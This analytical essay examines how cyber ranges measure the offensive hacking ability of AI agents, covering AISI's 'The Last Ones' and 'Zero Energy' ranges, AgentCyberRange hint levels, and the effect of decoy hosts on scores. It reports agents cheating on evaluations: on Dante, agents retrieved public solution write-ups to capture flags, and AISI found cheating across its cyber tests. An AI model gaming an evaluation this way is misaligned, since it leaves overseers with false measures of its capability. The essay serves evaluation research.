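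The median time of people with known experience, working alone under the same rules as the agent, would be a better baseline. It costs more because somebody has to recruit and pay them. The rules also have to cover repeated attempts, since a researcher can report an agent's best run out of ten, while a person can attempt a lab for the first time only once. Cloud Range's promise of equal pressures is even harder to keep. An angry manager on the phone may unsettle an analyst, but an agent would get the same complaint only as text, if it receives it at all.

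### Solutions that anyone can read

People who finish a practice lab often publish a write-up, a step-by-step account of how they did it. Reading the next step is a sensible way to learn for someone who has been stuck for an hour, but if a test taker does the same, the test measures web searching instead of the intended skill.

This happened on Dante, where the team of agents running on Opus 4.6 captured 19 flags, the highest count in the experiment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues checked the record and found that the team had retrieved public write-ups. They invalidated the run and could verify only 14 flags as captured by real attacks, the same number that one agent had found alone. Without the check, they would have reported 70% instead of 52% and credited the improvement to teamwork. Even 14 may be too high, because a write-up covers the whole network and could have pointed the agents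 towards flags that they then captured by a real attack.

The researchers added a rule against cheating to the agents' instructions, and they say it reduced the behaviour. But an instruction works only if the agent follows it, so they recommend stronger measures, such as cutting the range off from the internet or automatically tracing how an agent obtained each flag. Cutting the connection makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look up a software manual. It also doesn't remove what a model learned from write-ups before the test.

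Hack The Box's answer is to release new targets every week. *Benchmarking AI security* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), a post on the company's blog, argues that agents cannot have learned these in advance. This argument is strong on the day of release but weakens as players publish solutions. Weekly releases also conflict with another of the company's products, a record of an agent's performance over time. If the targets change between two tests, a higher score may mean the new ones are easier, and if they stay the same, their solutions have had time to spread. An operator could keep a fixed set of private targets for comparisons, but it would then have to pay people to produce the human baseline, which it gets free from public labs.

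Keeping exercises private also makes results harder to check. The CYBER RANGES exercises are protected from write-ups because they are not public, but other researchers cannot inspect the network to judge how easy it was.

### What a flag or a lesson measures

Flags are a convenient way to mark a learner's progress, but they vary greatly in difficulty. One of the Hack The Box hints quoted by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, "I am nuts and bolts about you", points to a flag in robots.txt, a public file that lists pages search engines should skip. Anyone who thinks to open the file gets the flag without breaking in. Since every flag counts the same, capturing 14 out of 27 doesn't mean that the agent got halfway to controlling the network.

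b3rt0ll0 replies that AI Range also logs the commands an agent runs, the attacks it attempts and how the systems respond, and that its scores reflect efficiency, strategy and obedience to security policy. Logs would certainly expose a copied answer. Turning them into a score requires a decision on how much a quick attack is worth compared with a careful one, and b3rt0ll0 does not publish the weights. For the CYBER RANGES exercises, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead counted the machines over which the agent had full control. That is closer to what an intruder wants, although it had problems of its own. In the exercise with two organisations, the agent's score was 16 out of 15, because it had also taken over machines that were missing from the original list.

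Ghanem makes the other common complaint, that a lesson usually tests one weakness at a time. Scores on such lessons can overstate how well an agent would do in a network. In the 2025 contest, the AI teams succeeded on 95% of the easy challenges. An agent with that success rate on single steps would complete a chain of ten only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten) if the steps were independent. Even that estimate is optimistic, because in a network the agent also has to work out what to try next, which a lesson's designer has already decided.

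Operators can answer that their catalogues include whole networks, such as Dante, as well as lessons. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security company SpecterOps, agrees with the critics about the smaller tasks. It argues that condensed scenarios favour the short-term memory of AI models, while large networks demand the longer reasoning at which the models struggle. SpecterOps has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells large ranges to governments and AI developers. Its datasheet, *AI Capability Testing at Enterprise Scale* (2026), nevertheless advertises "known completion paths", which let an evaluator confirm that the range is solvable and see where an agent left the route. An agent that finds a route the designers did not anticipate would need a different kind of scoring.

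## The case for ranges built to measure AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release, used capture-the-flag tasks in its early automated tests of hacking skill. By February 2025 it was shifting most of its commissioning to whole networks of its own. Ghanem explained the change in his talk on range design, arguing that tasks made for human players leave out much of what makes a company's network hard to attack. He thought building from scratch was better than repairing those tasks.

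### What capture-the-flag tasks leave out

In a capture-the-flag task, a participant attacks a vulnerable server to find a string called a flag. These tasks suited AISI, which often had only a short time with each new model. A program can grade an attempt by checking the submitted string against the correct one, and public competitions come with results from hundreds of people. AISI first commissioned its own tasks because it thought it knew better than competition organisers which risks to model. It later adapted public ones, even though their solutions were online.

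A flag records only success or failure, so an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that never started. Evaluators can partly fix this by dividing a task into checkpoints or by using software to review the record of each attempt and report where the agent got stuck.

Ghanem blames most of the other gaps on habit, since people who write new tasks tend to copy existing ones. Nearly all the tasks run on Linux servers, so they don't test an agent's skill with Windows, which many company networks rely on. They reward finding a string, but a thief also has to get the data out of the network. Most consist of a few containers (lightweight packages that each run a program or two) that can all see each other, so an agent can map the whole network with a quick scan.

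A real intruder may spend a long time finding out what is on a network and which leads are false. Ghanem calls much of this work "incredibly boring", which explains why nobody puts it in a game. He also thinks it is probably one of the bottlenecks where evaluators most need to compare models with people. These tasks also rarely include good monitoring, and Ghanem says he would probably check first whether a model can stay hidden from it.

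Training ranges are a better starting point because many of them already contain several machines. Ghanem objects that their action spaces are artificially narrow, meaning that a participant has few sensible things to try next. In a lesson on stolen passwords, the network contains a password to steal and nothing else worth attacking. An attacker in a real company may follow several weaknesses that lead nowhere and has to decide when to give up on each. An agent on the training range never faces that decision, so its score doesn't measure how well it would make it.

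### What a measurement range needs

Ghanem's requirements follow from these gaps. A measurement range should run several operating systems, and firewalls should separate its machines so that an agent has to work out how to get from one part to another. It also needs monitoring like a real company's, so that evaluators can see which of the agent's actions would have raised an alarm.

The information on the machines also has to be consistent. If a document on one machine describes another part of the network, the description should be true, so that an attacker can use the clue later. Ghanem warns that software that generates ranges automatically tends to sacrifice this consistency. Such software picks weaknesses from a stock and combines them into different routes, but it has trouble producing a coherent story across all the machines.

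His last requirement is to score by effect, which means checking whether the attacker achieved the intended result. In the small office described earlier, evaluators could check whether the customer records had reached a machine outside the network, instead of hiding a flag in the database. For an industrial site, Ghanem suggests imitating a controller and checking whether the agent changed the controller's behavior.

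Scoring by effect gives full credit to an agent that reaches the goal by a route nobody planned. It also gives no credit for a flag copied from a published solution. It doesn't remove every shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators still have to read the record of an attempt to learn how the agent got its result.

Because of these requirements, AISI chose to run complete virtual machines, one inside another, on its own servers. It could have added imitation firewalls to its existing containers, but it would still have struggled to run Windows and realistic monitoring. Ghanem said this setup gave AISI very deep control over the network, though one of its ranges later lost an important security feature as a result.

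### Which features deserve realism

The list implies that a feature should be realistic if changing it would change what the attacker can do next or how much effort that takes. The table applies this rule to six features of the small office, where an attacker starts on the web server and tries to reach the customer database.

| Feature | What happens to the attacker if the designers change it | Realistic on a measurement range? |
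|---|---|---|
| Company logo on the login page | Nothing | No |
| Briefing video | Nothing, if the written goal contains the same facts | No |
| Saved administrator password | Without it, the planned route to the file server closes | Yes, including where and how somebody saved it |
| Firewall rule protecting the database | A looser rule would let the attacker skip the file server | Yes |
| Number of documents in the shared folder | The search gets longer or shorter | Yes, if the attacker has to search |
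| Staff's alert screen | Nothing, unless somebody watches it and can act | Only if there is a defender |

An exercise for the office's own staff would need the alert screen and might well use the briefing video.

The rule applies to what a feature does for the attacker, so the same object can matter in one range and not in another. A logo would matter if it were the only place where the company's name appeared and employees used the name in their passwords. The designers would then need to keep the name, but they could show it in plain text without the artwork. The firewall has to block the right connections, but its make and version matter only if that version has a weakness an attacker could use.

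Some features matter only in combination. If the saved password is in a file called "passwords", an agent can find it with one search, and the 40,000 documents in the folder add almost no work. If the password is in the middle of a handover note that contains no obvious keyword, the agent may have to read a large part of the folder. At 500 tokens per document, reading everything would take 20 million tokens, a fifth of the 100 million that AISI allowed for an attempt on its ranges. Adding thousands of documents but leaving the password easy to search for makes the network look more realistic without making the test harder.

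Designers can check their judgement by building two versions of a network and running the same agent on both many times. However, a few attempts on each version will reveal only large effects, and every attempt costs money, so designers will have to decide on most features by reasoning instead of testing.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's first two ranges of this kind were "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack chain has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an agent starts without login credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches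 a protected database. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The table shows how many attempts on "The Last Ones" completed all 32 steps. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Result published | Complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
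| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 (earlier reports gave 2) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Two strongest closed models, not named | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the July figures in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

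The counts for GPT-5.5 conflict. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both reported two complete attempts, while AISI gave three in its May post and did not explain the difference. The May figure is better to use because it is later and comes from the institute that ran the test. The choice affects only whether GPT-5.5 tied with the first version of Mythos Preview or came just behind it. With ten attempts, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% for two successes and about 7% to 65% for three.

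The rise from three to six for Mythos Preview is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap of at least this size would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence, because the newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before.

Counting complete attempts can make models look further apart than their average number of steps does. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Since three of the ten Mythos Preview attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got about as far as Opus 4.6, averaging 17 steps, although its one complete attempt puts it ahead in the table. The gap between Kimi K3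 and the strongest US models, which averaged 28.5 steps, is much more convincing.

A range can also measure a different skill from the one its name suggests. When Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" in April, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. The failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment because it never had the chance to use any. Evaluators who want to measure that skill could start some attempts at the control system.

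AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still getting further as its budget approached 100 million tokens, and expected it to improve with more. The completion rates therefore probably understate what someone with a larger budget could achieve. On the other hand, neither range had defenders, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

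### What a foothold leaves untested

That conclusion depends on the attacker already being inside. When an audience member asked Ghanem about tricking employees into giving up their passwords, he answered that AISI's ranges started just after the attacker had gained access. Attackers can get in many ways, and AISI wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards. AISI had also cut back its studies of spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) because Ghanem thought the danger was already well supported by evidence.

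This division of work is sensible, but it leaves out the steps between choosing a company and getting into it. An attacker has to find a weak point from outside or persuade an employee to make a mistake, and may fail. Ghanem added that AISI did not test whether an agent already inside could use employees to get further.

A completion rate on such a range therefore applies only once the agent is inside the network. If an agent can get into only 5% of companies of a certain kind, and reaches its goal in 60% of attempts once inside, it would succeed against 3% of them. That is a small risk for any one company, but it might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands with little effort.

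The position of the foothold also affects difficulty. In the small office, the web server can open the shared folder with the saved password. An agent that started on a receptionist's laptop without access to that folder would face a different and probably harder problem, even if every other machine were the same. Two ranges with the same number of steps are comparable only if the attacker starts in a similar position in both, so published results should include the starting machine and account as well as the goal.

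### Who builds the ranges

AISI had help from SpecterOps, the security company whose large ranges are discussed earlier. The company's sales page quotes the institute's thanks for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps also sells training, including ranges where security teams practise taking over accounts and moving through a network.

A firm that builds ranges for people could also build them for AI agents. Much of the work is the same, because in both cases the firm has to set up Windows machines, accounts and permissions that behave as they would in a company, and make sure the attack is possible. The specification differs, because a lesson needs a clear route to the skill it teaches, while Ghanem's list requires a network in which the route is hard to find.

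SpecterOps divides customers slightly differently. Its datasheet says it builds ranges to challenge experienced professionals, and contrasts these ranges with artificial scenarios designed for automated testing. This conflicts with Ghanem's argument less than it seems to, since his complaint was mostly about lessons that test one weakness at a time. A network that can occupy an experienced attacker for days already meets several of his requirements. SpecterOps also says it bases its scenarios on attacks its staff carry out for clients, so its skill probably comes at least as much from breaking into companies as from teaching.

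### The builders' idea of an attack

The main objection to a purpose-built range is that it reflects its builders' idea of an attack. UK AISI and CAISI list the "intentional attack path" in "The Last Ones" among the ways it differs from a real network. The builders planted weaknesses that connect, so an agent can assume that a way through exists. A real company's network may have no way through, and the agent would have to decide when to stop.

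SpecterOps calls its scenarios the "greatest hits" of the routes its staff have used against clients. That is good evidence that each route is plausible, but it also means the scenarios include only attacks that worked. An agent that does well has shown that it can follow routes human experts already know. It might do worse in a company where those routes are closed, or it might find others that the builders never considered. AISI also had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to average out one firm's preferences, and for that reason it left them out of its estimate of how fast capabilities were growing.

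AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", partly answers the objection. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted attack route. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate groups of Windows machines for the office, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The agent's goal was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator of the research machines.

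According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to the end, and an infrastructure fault cut one other attempt short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median time needed was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of its fastest attempt.

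The builders laid out no route, so these successes can't come from following one. The agents developed their own techniques, and AISI had not seen this kind of experimental research on its earlier ranges. Without a route, there are no set steps to count, so it is harder to tell how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

The builders still chose the machines and their settings, and they misconfigured the router. The error let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside, which AISI had not intended. The design rule covers features like this because they change what the attacker can do next, yet the error was still there after five months of design, building and securing. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between the parts of the network and test agents from starting positions both outside and inside it, which would show how much of their success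 depended on the error.

AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal. They did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, a setup Ghanem had chosen to control the network. The goal on the range was to steal a login secret, so by the design rule these protections were among the most important features to make realistic.

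Other differences from a real company could push the result either way. "Zero Energy" is small, has no employees or old neglected machines, and does not use the cloud services that most companies rely on for logins. Old machines would give an attacker more to search through but also more weaknesses to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what these models could do on this network, because a bigger budget or better software might improve their results. It does not follow for a live company, where security staff might notice the attack and respond.

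Tests by other organisations help show whether a result depends on one builder's choices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on the FrontierCyber tasks, which use current commercial software and hardware with no planted weakness or set route. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore showed a large improvement on both Irregular's tasks and AISI's range, although success against a product is weaker evidence that a model can find a way through a whole company.

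Few outsiders can inspect AISI's ranges, a drawback they share with private commercial exercises. *AgentCyberRange* is open, so other researchers can examine and rerun it, but with the usual risk that solutions spread. A range that took five months to build is hard to replace once its solution is public. NCSC's review of "Zero Energy" is a compromise that lets an expert body see the design while the solution stays private. The review would be more convincing if the reviewer came from outside the British government and could also run the tests.

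## How much of the search the range does for the attacker

Designers of training ranges and designers of measurement ranges disagree first about how much help attackers should get in finding the next machine to attack. In an exercise for people, the storyline leads participants through most of the search. A briefing names the suspicious server and a hint points to the right log, so that everybody reaches the lesson before the session ends. An intruder in a company network has no such guidance. Most of the machines there don't help the intruder get any further, and the intruder usually learns this by spending time on them.

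Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *PACEbench* that many tests of AI agents rest on a "presumption of guilt", because the agent knows before it starts that the machine is vulnerable. That is sensible in a lesson on one technique, but practice labs with whole networks also make the search easier. Dante, the Hack The Box lab on which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents, has almost two flags per machine, so a player can reasonably expect to find a flag on most of them.

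Steering is also useful in measurement. If an agent gets stuck on the first machine, evaluators can't see what it could do on the fifth, and a hint can get it past that point. But it becomes a problem when nobody records how much help the agent had. If an evaluator turns a training exercise into a test for agents and keeps its briefing, the briefing does part of the search, and nobody can tell from the score how much. Researchers at Fudan University addressed this by giving agents the same tasks with three levels of help.

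### The tasks and hint levels in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange*, which the Fudan team published in June 2026, has two sets of tasks. The first consists of 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. When the team collected them, 56 of these were public and 18 were not. The team added the other 36 itself, behind ordinary pages that an agent has to find first. The second set consists of eight cyber ranges with 156 hosts in total, of which only 43 lie on an attack chain and the other 113 are decoys. Each range has 15 to 23 hosts in three to seven separate parts, and only a few machines connect one part to the next, so an agent cannot survey the whole network from its starting point.

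The hints differ between the two sets. For a web application, an agent without hints receives only the site's address. The middle level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the full level adds the type of each vulnerability. For a network, an agent without hints receives only the entry points. The middle level adds a map of the network's parts and the machines that connect them. The full level adds the known weaknesses and sometimes the places where passwords have leaked.

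An agent has up to 150 steps to attack a web application and 500 to attack a network, with a two-hour limit on each attempt. A step is one round of replying and acting. Agents must prove each success by its effect. To get credit for an attack on a database, for example, an agent must read out a random string that the evaluators put there. Software then checks that the agent used one of the listed pages, so that it can't get credit for one vulnerability by exploiting another of the same type. In the networks, the agent must leave a marker file on each host it controls. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must go into a folder that only an administrator can write to.

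The main web score counts only vulnerabilities on a list of known ones. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image workflows, but the flaw did not count because it was not on the list. An agent with a low score may therefore have found vulnerabilities that are not listed.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed, averaged over three attempts.

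| Model | Web, no hints | Web, pages named | Web, pages and types | Network, no hints | Network, map | Network, map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
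| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue. All six models are older than the GPT-6 models that later completed AISI's "Zero Energy" range, so the table is better evidence about the effect of hints than about what the best agents can do now.

### Why a map helped so little

On the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 53 vulnerabilities without hints, out of a possible 330 over three attempts. When it knew which pages were vulnerable, it found 106. When it also knew the type of each vulnerability, it found only three more. Without hints, the model therefore missed about half of the vulnerabilities it could exploit simply because it had not found the right pages.

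GPT-5.5 also did worse when the vulnerable page was further from the site's front page. It detected 35% of the vulnerabilities that took two interactions to reach (such as following a link or filling in a form) and 11% of those that took six. The drop probably reflects the difficulty of finding the pages, since naming them improved its results, though deeper vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. Search was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-5.5 still missed two thirds of the vulnerabilities when given full hints.

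In the networks, the middle hint, the map, made almost no difference. The published percentages fit a total of 41 scored targets, or 123 over three attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 reached 39 of the 123 without hints, 40 with the map and 57 with full hints. Three of the other five models did slightly worse with the map than without it, but the largest drop was 4.5 percentage points and could easily be chance.

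The two middle hints have the same name but save the agent different amounts of work. An agent given the address of a vulnerable page doesn't have to search for that page. A map shows an agent how to get from one part of the network to another, but it includes every decoy, and the agent still has to work out which machines are worth attacking.

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other models and networks. Their software automatically assembles ranges from publicly known vulnerabilities, with three vulnerable machines in a row. Given only the entry address and the goal, the four models completed 4.5% to 15.4% of the ranges. A map raised each model's score by 2 to 5 percentage points. Naming the vulnerable services and their published flaws, and supplying any login details needed, added another 17 to 36 points.

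A shorter search can't explain all of that larger gain, because full hints reveal not only which machine to attack but also what is wrong with it and sometimes a password for it. A model may also recognise a published flaw from its catalogue number and recall how others have exploited it, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A storyline typically gives a partial hint, such as "the intruder went on to the file server", which names the next machine but not its weakness. Neither team tested hints of that kind on its networks, so neither result shows exactly how much a storyline helps.

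Taking hints away is another way to estimate their value. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took 33 tasks from an earlier benchmark whose instructions disclosed details such as the entry point and the route, and cut the instructions to the range of network addresses and the goal. The paper's own agent then solved 8 tasks instead of 15 with one model, and 10 instead of 15 with another. A rival agent, VulnBot, solved 3 instead of 9 and 2 instead of 7. The models are now old and the numbers small, but every combination of agent and model lost at least a third of its successes. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore needs to see the instructions the agents were given.

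*AgentCyberRange* gives agents some help even at the level it calls no hints. The standard prompt for its networks lists the entry points, asks the agent to identify the exploitable one and adds, "Don't sink rounds equally across hardened/decoy entries." This tells the agent that a way in exists and that some of the entry points would waste its time. A real intruder would have to guess both. The prompt also recommends tools for reaching the inner parts of the network. This is much less help than a storyline gives, but even the lowest scores in the table were achieved with some help.

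### What a decoy host costs

Decoy hosts affect the result by using up the agent's budget. One of the eight Fudan ranges has six hosts on the attack chain and 14 decoys. Suppose an agent in that range needs 40 steps to take over each host on the chain and looks at every decoy before it finishes. The step counts here are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Steps on the chain | Steps on decoys | Total | Within 500 steps? |
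|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storyline names each next target | 6 × 40 = 240 | 0 | 240 | Yes |
| Each decoy takes 15 steps to rule out | 240 | 14 × 15 = 210 | 450 | Yes |
| Each decoy takes 30 steps to rule out | 240 | 14 × 30 = 420 | 660 | No |

The agent is equally skilled at breaking into machines in all three rows. With the storyline, it finishes with more than half its budget unused, so it appears to complete the chain easily. At 30 steps per decoy, it fails to complete the chain. It can spend up to 18 steps per decoy and still finish, because 18 × 14 brings the total to 492 steps, while 19 × 14 brings it to 506, which is over budget.

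A range that scores each host separately, as the Fudan ranges do, would give partial credit to an agent that fails to complete the chain. In the last case, if the agent meets the decoys at an even rate, it needs 110 steps for each host on the chain and controls four of the six when the budget runs out.

The decoys also test how well an agent chooses which hosts to work on. An agent that could dismiss half of the decoys after three steps each, and needed 30 for each of the others, would use 240 + 21 + 210 = 471 steps and complete the chain. Experienced testers do something similar, prioritizing machines that run a promising service or probably lead somewhere valuable. The Fudan team found that the agents were often bad at this and used many steps on hosts with no weakness.

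The time it takes to rule out a decoy depends on what is on it. In one of the Fudan ranges, GPT-5.5 looked at a storage service, found it empty and moved on. Liu and colleagues used fully patched copies of common applications such as WordPress as decoys, and an agent can spend much longer testing one of those before giving up. Two ranges with 14 decoys each can therefore require very different amounts of searching.

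Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of network size. They placed each of 287 attack chains in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines, changing only the background machines.

| Model | Completed, 7 machines | Completed, 50 machines | Median tool calls, 7 machines | Median tool calls, 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 | 177 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 | 189 |
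| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 | 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 | 106 |

Every model scored about ten percentage points lower in the large networks than in the small ones, and made 51% to 74% more tool calls. Jiang and colleagues calculated a margin of error of 16 points around each drop, so they could not rule out that network size had no effect. Their method is very cautious, however. A conventional calculation, which treats a model's results in the small and large networks as independent, gives margins of about 7 to 8 points. All four drops are larger than that, so the effect is probably real.

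This comparison probably also understates how much work searching takes. The agents had full hints, so they knew which services were vulnerable and didn't need to examine the other machines. Even so, they made 36 to 84 more calls when the network had 43 extra machines, or roughly one or two per machine. An agent without hints would have to examine each machine properly. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the size of the network for agents without hints.

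The time limit may explain part of the drop. Each attempt had a limit of one hour, and in the largest networks the median attempt took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, including some delays that didn't count toward the limit. Many of these attempts must have run out of time, and some might have succeeded with more. The limit can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.6 Luna lost about as much with a median of 35 minutes. In the Fudan tests, GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per network attempt, so the two-hour limit probably also stopped many of its attempts before they reached 500 steps.

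Decoys also lengthen the record that the software sends back to the model at every step. If the agent has a limit on total tokens, 5,000 tokens of decoy output at step 20 would use up another 2.4 million by step 500, unless the software shortens the record. The extra output can also make relevant facts harder for the model to find. Mai and colleagues tested this on single machines by running up to seven harmless services beside one vulnerable service. Their agent, which retrieves only the parts of the record relevant to its next decision, did no worse on the busiest machines than on the emptiest. When they turned this feature off for one model, the agent got into 39 of the 230 machines instead of 118, and the busiest machines made up the largest share of those it lost. With the same models, 21 of VulnBot's 27 successes were on machines with three or fewer harmless services. The same number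 of decoys may therefore defeat one agent and barely affect another that uses the same model.

Liu and colleagues report that several models could exploit a certain flaw when the vulnerable machine was alone, but that none could when it was among harmless ones, even with 150 steps instead of 80. This much-quoted kind of result is weaker than it looks. They label the mixed test with the term they define for networks in which every machine is vulnerable, so either the label or the description must be wrong. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far behind current ones.

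### A company wiki as the way in

In exercises for people, the story is usually background to the technical problem, but on a measurement range the attacker may need parts of it to advance. One of the Fudan ranges has a company wiki, an internal website where employees record procedures and notes. The attacker must take over the wiki's server, then read the wiki as an employee would and find login details for the company's source code repository. The code reveals a flaw in another application, and that flaw gives the attacker control of the next machine.

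No agent completed this chain without hints. They could break into the wiki's server but did not search its pages systematically, so they never found the login details. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed in the same way with the same prompt and budget. In another range, however, GPT-5.5 took an administrator's login details from a database it controlled and used them in the next part of the network. Searching a database for accounts is a familiar step, but searching a wiki means reading many pages written for other purposes.

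The instructions may have contributed to the failure. The prompt tells agents that the score rewards reaching many hosts, and adds "Keep moving." An agent that follows this advice has a reason not to spend 30 steps reading a wiki. The Fudan team concludes that the agents don't behave like experienced testers, which may be true, but an experienced tester given the same instructions might also have hurried on. Rerunning the range with a neutral prompt would show which explanation is right.

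The wiki shows why designers of a measurement range need to separate content an attacker can use from atmosphere, rather than simply strip out the story. A page with login details gives the attacker a route, so it is an affordance. A list of staff names may be one too, if account names are based on them. The company's history and the football sweepstake results change nothing for the attacker, so designers can copy them from anywhere or leave them out.

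Some content shortens the attacker's search by ruling machines out. Suppose the wiki in the earlier calculation contains an up-to-date list of servers and their purposes. If the agent spends 20 steps finding and reading it, and can then ignore ten of the 14 decoys, it needs 240 + 20 + (4 × 30) = 380 steps. The attempt that failed at 660 steps now succeeds, although nobody removed a machine or weakened a password. A designer who adds a helpful document to make the range more realistic can make the test much easier without noticing.

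Outdated content can also make the search harder. Real wikis contain old passwords that no longer work and instructions for servers that were shut down years ago. A few such pages would make the search more realistic, as long as the page's date or a later note accounts for the error. An attacker can learn to distrust an old page, but learns nothing useful from accidental contradictions, which appear when the designers or their software describe the network inconsistently.

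Even pages that only add atmosphere matter in large numbers, because they hide the useful page, as the 40,000 documents in the small office can hide the saved password. Designers therefore need to choose the number of these pages carefully, but not their content.

Designers can ask where a real intruder would have learned each fact in the training version's briefing. If the intruder would have found it in a document, an email or a configuration file, the fact belongs there, and the agent should have to use steps to find it. If a real intruder could not have learned it, it should not be in the test.

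### What the containers leave out

The Fudan ranges make searching more realistic than a lesson does, but they are limited because their hosts are Docker containers, the lightweight packages that Ghanem criticised in capture-the-flag tasks. The team addressed one of his criticisms by dividing the containers among separate networks, so that an agent cannot see them all at once. It also installed common business software on them, including systems for building and testing code. Some ranges also have active defences against intruders.

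A container usually holds one application and little else. A server that people have used for years has old backups, forgotten scripts, several services and the leftovers of previous administrators, so an attacker has more to look through and more chances of finding something. Ruling out a container probably takes less time than ruling out a real server, so a count of 113 decoys may overstate how much searching the ranges require.

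The ranges also have no Windows domain, the system many companies use to manage their computers and accounts centrally. Leaving it out changes the search as much as the technical skills involved. In a domain, an ordinary account can usually look up other accounts, groups and machines in a central directory. This gives an attacker something like the map in the middle hint, and often also shows who administers which machine. The attacker then has to trace permissions through a long list. Agents that do badly at scanning containers might do well at this, or the reverse, and the Fudan results can't show which. Jiang and colleagues' ranges have the same gap because they also consist of Linux containers.

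The Fudan team also left out phishing and attacks on cloud accounts and suppliers. An agent has to enter through an externally facing service, whereas an intruder who had tricked an employee would start on that person's laptop. The laptop would have email, shared folders and saved logins, so the intruder would begin mostly by reading rather than scanning. The wiki chain suggests that agents were weakest at this kind of work in early 2026. A range without phishing victims could therefore make agents look more capable than they are, even though they lose an easy way in.

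### An experiment to choose the number of decoys

More decoys make a range harder, so a designer can't choose how many to include based on difficulty alone. The right number is the one at which an agent's success on the range best predicts its success in the kind of network the range represents. To find it, the designer has to measure how success falls as decoys are added and find out how much fruitless searching an attacker has to do in a real network.

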